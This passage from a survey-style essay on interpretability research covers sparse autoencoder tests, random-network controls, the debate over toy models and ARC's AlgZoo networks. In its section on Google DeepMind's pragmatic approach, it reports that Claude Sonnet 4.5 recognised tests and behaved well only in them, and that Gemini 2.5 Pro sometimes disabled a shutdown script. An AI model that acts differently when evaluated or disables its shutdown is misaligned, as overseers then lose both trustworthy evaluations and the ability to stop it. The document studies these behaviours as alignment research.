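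### Dictionaries that miss or divide features

Toy data allow a stricter test because researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When the features ranged from very common to very rare, as they seem to in language models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each vector, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. The simpler data therefore contained enough information to recover the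 features, but the other methods found a different way to rebuild the vectors. A figure such as the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet therefore doesn't measure how many of the model's features a dictionary has found. Failing to find rare features could also matter for safety, since dangerous behaviour may be rare.

Othello-GPT allowed researchers to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a trained network. Templeton and colleagues had pointed out that dictionary learning would have avoided the mistaken assumption that the network labels discs as black and white. But in 2024, Robert Aizi reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 features of the board state.

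Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and deliberately handicapped the SAEs. In one version, they set the dictionary's directions at random and never changed them. In another, they froze the random encoder, and in a third, they let each direction move only slightly from its random start. If the usual tests reward finding the right features, these versions should do much worse:

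| Test | Normal training | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row weakens a common defence of SAEs, that a feature must be real if changing it has the intended effect. But the third version is less random than it sounds. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with an entirely different, useful direction, which is high for a space with thousands of dimensions. Part of each handicapped SAE also trained normally. The results show that these tests barely distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones, but they don't show that normal training learns nothing.

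There may also be no single correct dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model. Some entries from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one when added to it, so the smaller one had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary and found that many were combinations of simpler ones, so the larger dictionary had not reached basic units either. This counts against Bricken's conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach a set of true features. Paulo and Belrose reported in the same year that even SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The matches for Arabic and Hebrew script may therefore be closer than average.

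Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That is sensible if a dictionary is a tool, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes to list everything a model represents. A safety auditor, for example, would need to know that the list is complete.

### Results on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, and the team changed its research strategy. Korznikov's group cites this work alongside other studies in which SAEs performed poorly on such tasks or failed to generalise.

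Templeton and colleagues had already argued for using SAEs even when other methods exist. A probe needs labelled examples for each concept, while an SAE takes a lot of compute to train once and then supplies millions of features. It can also reveal features nobody thought to look for, such as the one for internal conflict that was active just before Claude claimed to have forgotten a word. In a few case studies, they calculated directions by subtracting activations on one or a few contrasting examples. They could not interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended.

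That comparison favours SAEs because the alternative had so few training examples. Probes do better in tests where researchers already know the concept and have plenty of labelled data. These results are compatible if SAEs are mainly useful for discovering which concepts to look for, after which a probe may be better at detecting them.

### What a random control can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a problem similar to one neuroscientists demonstrated in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for false positives. The paper cites Heap's study, along with cases where probes, saliency maps and circuit searches produced plausible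 explanations of random networks.

The paper's example uses a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The usual statistical correction accounts for the correlations but not for the probe's accuracy, because a random network still preserves information about which words a sentence contains. Results from a trained network should therefore be compared with results from the same method on a random network, rather than with chance.

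The proposed test is to run the whole analysis on several randomised networks and count how many do as well as the trained one. If the trained network beats all of 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Other controls are narrower. For example, randomising a single block tests whether that block matters, and analysing a partly trained copy tests whether a finding depends on the later stages of training.

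The paper describes such controls as computationally light, and many are, including rotating a layer's activations and shuffling labels. For SAEs, the full comparison takes a lot of computation because each randomised network needs its own dictionary. Most researchers could not train twenty dictionaries with 34 million entries each, though smaller ones could still expose a bad measure.

Passing the test is also just a first step. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. This happened in the dispute over networks that combine shuffles of five cards, where both groups' explanations matched structure that a random network would lack.

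The paper answers several possible objections. Many of the improvements to methods so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical, which answers researchers who might prefer developing better methods to adding statistics. Those who believe that each network implements one true algorithm still need evidence of which one it is. Testing whether an explanation is useful also requires a baseline, even for people who care only about usefulness. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing. Much of the Haiku study is exploratory in this sense, because the researchers used its graphs to propose mechanisms, which they then tested by intervening on the model.

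### Small-model ideas in the Claude studies

The studies of Sonnet and Haiku rely heavily on ideas from much smaller networks, but they have changed or abandoned several of them:

| Idea | Where it came from | In the Claude studies |
|---|---|---|
| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | Toy models of superposition | Kept, as the reason for using dictionaries |
| Circuits connect features | InceptionV1 | Kept, with learned features instead of neurons |
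| Where a head attends and what it copies are separate questions | Attention-only transformers | Kept, but the graphs answer only the second |
| A fixed set of attention heads performs a task | GPT-2 small | Replaced by a separate graph for each prompt |
| Researchers can read circuits directly from the weights | InceptionV1 | Mostly set aside because of interference, though it worked for adding small numbers |

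Explaining single prompts instead of whole tasks makes the results less general. Wang's group claimed to explain how GPT-2 small handles a whole class of sentences, and other researchers could test that claim on new ones. Researchers can't use a graph for the Dallas prompt to predict how the model handles other questions unless they find the same features and connections in those cases.

By November 2026, the alternatives to SAEs included methods that depart further from the small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers two of them. In one, researchers train a model with sparse weights to make it easier to interpret from the start, rather than trying to separate its features later. In the other, they train a language model to describe activations in words, as with the activation oracle that Szablewski's group tested. The oracle can answer a question about a model without identifying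 any feature or circuit, so researchers have to check its answers in some other way.

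## The dispute over generalising from a few models

By 2025, researchers had tested many findings from small networks on larger ones, with mixed results. Some stopped expecting much from small networks, while others thought the field had given up on them too early. Both sides make claims about networks that nobody has examined, so they disagree partly about what researchers can infer about those networks from the few they have studied.

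### The case for starting small

Neel Nanda made a case for toy language models when he released twelve of them, with one to four layers each. Their inputs and outputs are ordinary text, with little room for complicated processing in between. Nanda accepted that understanding toy models is nobody's final goal, but thought they could help in two ways. They might contain circuits that recur in large models, as induction heads do, and knowledge of those heads had already helped researchers untangle the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Toy models might also teach researchers how to study transformers in general. He was less sure of the second, because some techniques that work well on toy models are less effective on larger ones. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of work, provided that researchers kept checking whether it did.

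Induction heads are his best example, but they may be unusually likely to recur. Trott points out that their function is defined by tokens, which every language model processes, rather than by a human concept. Finding an earlier match is also an obvious way to predict the next token, so training should reward it in almost any language model. Neither point applies as well to a circuit that rules out a repeated name. The recurrence of induction heads is therefore weak evidence that circuits for narrower tasks will recur.

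Neuroscientists have a similar debate. *Not playing around*, an essay on brain research in The Transmitter, argues that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why it would work on a larger system. Its example is a network with a single hidden neuron, which researchers used to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They developed a method that silences combinations instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

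This is a good argument for trying methods on toy models first, but it doesn't apply to methods that succeed there. Even a failure can mislead if the toy model is unusual, as the InterpBench networks were in having very small gradients. The Transmitter also concedes that some things appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in deep vision networks. *the pea the mouse and the llm* defends toy problems by comparing them to Mendel's peas and laboratory mice, but accepts that many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

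### Problems chosen because they are easy

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the field was avoiding the problems that justified it. Interpretability was supposed to find hidden flaws in high-stakes AI systems, but its best-known papers explained curve detection, repeated tokens, the name task and modular addition. The researchers did not explain how they had picked these tasks. If they had tried several and reported only the one that worked, the results would make the methods look better than they are.

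Casper accepted that GPT-2 small is not a toy, but thought the name task had been chosen for convenience. In a prompt he wrote, Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie would like roller skates, and the prompt ends "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so a model that removed repeated names would answer "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". This is only one prompt, but like the later tests with both names repeated, it shows that the published procedure explains only a restricted set of the sentences the model can complete correctly.

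Casper also objected that these tasks have trivial solutions, which makes it easy for a person to guess the mechanism. Engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down, so he expected the dangerous mechanisms in advanced systems to be much harder to guess. Modular addition has since turned out to be a poor example of an easy case, because the mechanism was not trivial and several groups have disagreed about it for years. That weakens Casper's claim that researchers had an easy time, but it gives little reason for more optimism about large models.

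Casper also complained that papers showed their clearest examples. He looked at feature visualizations from a deep layer of a later Inception network and found them much harder to describe than the published ones. His complaint has less support for InceptionV1 itself, where volunteers did only slightly better on the units that researchers had singled out than on random ones.

A related worry, that a method can work well on a familiar model and few others, has better support. The usual settings for feature visualization worked poorly outside InceptionV1, and the method that did best on GPT-2 small in the MIB benchmark was mediocre on Qwen.

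Casper wanted exploratory work to take up a smaller share of the field's effort, not to stop, and he praised the studies of curve detectors and modular addition for their thoroughness. He also wanted benchmarks that measure whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, control the model, or replace it with something simpler. Supporters of interpretability have made similar requests. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's search for deep theories but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems that only show how a method works.

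### A network with 432 parameters

Others think the field moved on from small networks before it understood them. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with "partially understanding incredibly complex models".

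Its researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads the numbers one at a time. When it reads the number $x_t$, it updates its neurons $h$ by

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{hi}x_t),$$

and after the last number it turns $h$ into a score for each position.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
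|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Understood | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood | 99%, with more neurons |

The verdicts depend on an unusually strict definition. ARC defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, worked out from its weights instead of from examples. A useful estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Full understanding also requires that the explanation's total "surprise", measured in bits, be no larger than the amount of selection that training did to produce the network. Every check that could have gone either way adds to this total.

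The smallest network meets this standard. Its inputs divide into six regions, and in each one the gap between its two scores is a weighted difference of the two input numbers. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, the first four regions took 4, and the near-equality in the other two took 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training needed to find the network.

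Checking every region works perfectly on a toy network but is infeasible for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for features instead. Two of its 16 neurons work almost independently of the rest, and they update roughly as follows:

$$h_2 \to \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4 \to \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4).$$

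If the network reads 3, 1 and 5, the neurons take these values:

| Number read | $h_2$ | $h_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, so their sum is always the largest number so far. The researchers explained three more neurons in similar terms. Two of them track what the maximum would be without one of the recent numbers, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest. A handmade network built on this idea was more accurate than the trained one.

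Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. They also could not turn their partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. One reader later found a formula that fitted the activations of four neurons almost exactly, but did not derive it from the weights.

Much of the work on the reference models would fail this test. The artificial curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* were good evidence for an account of InceptionV1, but they came without an estimate of how well the real detectors perform. A reasonable reply is that a person can understand a mechanism well enough to edit it without being able to calculate its error rate. ARC itself doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

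The AlgZoo results still make it hard to believe that anyone is close to understanding a whole language model. ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. A larger model might do the same task in a way that is easier to understand, since it doesn't have to fit everything into 16 neurons, but that would need testing.

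### Judging interpretability by its uses

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up on complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without understanding much about how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

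The team now starts with a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and picks a "proxy task" on a current model to measure progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

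The team also drew on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. After six months it had learned little about whether they would be useful. Testing them on practical tasks, where they often did poorly, gave clearer evidence.

This approach leaves little room for the reference models. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend exploring toy models, GPT-2 small or models with planted behaviours, because a researcher could too easily study "weird quirks that will not generalise". Projects on these models need a stronger justification. Nanda (2025) made the case for the change in a talk given at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Earlier that year, the interviewer Robert Wiblin had reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

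The Sonnet case is impressive, but interpreting it requires knowing what the subtracted direction does. If that direction also carried information related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says it is important to check, and checking requires a better understanding of the model. The team also warns that proxies can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a test and miss real deception.

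The paper's criticism of small networks is hard to reconcile with some of its own examples. It lists the linear board representation in Othello-GPT, a small model, among the discoveries that show what interpretability researchers are good at. It also describes superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures, although the clearest demonstrations came from toy models.

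*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by an OpenAI researcher a few days later, defends the older goal. It argues that future systems will probably be very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. It compares deep understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements one by one. It proposes working up from small models, so that researchers would learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

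The post cites OpenAI's models with sparse weights as evidence of progress. Circuits in these models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the name task, while the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each. But OpenAI trained the sparse models to be interpretable, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can now explain GPT-2 small more simply. The post acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of. In the comments, a sceptic replied that self-repair and negative heads make even approximate explanations hard to trust in practice.

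Some critics object to measuring understanding by its immediate uses. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. Google DeepMind had anticipated the first objection and accepts that it might be right. It would like some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already want to.

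### What a sample of networks can support

All of these positions involve reasoning from networks that people have studied to networks that they haven't. Google DeepMind worries about generalising from small models to large ones, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises concerns about generalising from current models to future ones. Researchers can't draw a fair sample of either target group, because there is no clear boundary for which models count as large, and future models don't exist yet.

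How far a finding generalises also depends on the kind of claim it makes. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track noun phrases. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect that exact claim to generalise, but a claim about one of Trott's five kinds of correspondence might. Induction heads do fairly well on four of the five, and Trott knew of no study that had checked the fifth, which is whether they occupy a similar region of weight space.

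Such claims can come apart, as they did for previous-token heads in Pythia, whose timing recurred across seeds more reliably than their position. Trott tested the 36 models on ten English stories at 16 points in training. For a text of $n$ tokens, each head's score was the average attention that a token gave to the one before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1},$$

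where $A_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$.

When Trott used a different score, which compared this attention with the attention tokens gave to themselves, the findings about timing stayed the same but those about position changed.

In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and ended up attending more exclusively to the previous token. This pattern is more useful than simply concluding that the models are alike or different, because researchers could use it to predict how the heads will develop in a model of another size. Trott hopes that the field will eventually link many mechanisms to design choices in this way.

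So far the evidence covers one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, and Trott chose it partly because it was almost certain to appear in every model. The 36 models are a good sample of small Pythia models, but they don't represent language models in general well.

### Where the positions disagree

Everyone in this dispute accepts that findings from a small network do not transfer automatically. Nanda asked for careful checks when he recommended toy models, and Casper wanted some work on them to continue. They disagree more deeply about how much understanding is enough, how long researchers have, and how similar future systems will be to current ones. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and expects that the first truly dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, will look fairly similar to today's language models. Someone who expects such systems to arrive much later,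 or to have a very different design, has more reason to study general principles in small networks.

They also disagree about how much of a network needs explaining. Google DeepMind believes that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. It is content to leave most of the tail unexplained. ARC wants to explain everything that affects a network's accuracy, and its work on the 432-parameter network stalled in the attempt.

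Each position is open to evidence, though its supporters have rarely said what would change their minds. These results would count against them:

| Position | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Small models are a sound start | Predictions from small models usually fail in larger ones, except for basic behaviours such as copying |
| The field studies what is easy | Methods work about as well on tasks picked at random as on tasks that researchers chose |
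| Researchers don't yet understand even small models | Someone estimates the accuracy of networks like the 432-parameter one from their weights, as efficiently as by sampling |
| Usefulness is the best guide | Simple fixes fail on new models for reasons that a deeper explanation would have revealed |

The third test is the most precise. ARC has posed it as a public challenge and suggests averaging the results over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its weights, so that nobody can pass with a lucky guess.

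In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director also estimates the chances that its approach will work. The director describes two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks the first is very likely to be right and gives the second less than an even chance. Overall, the post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
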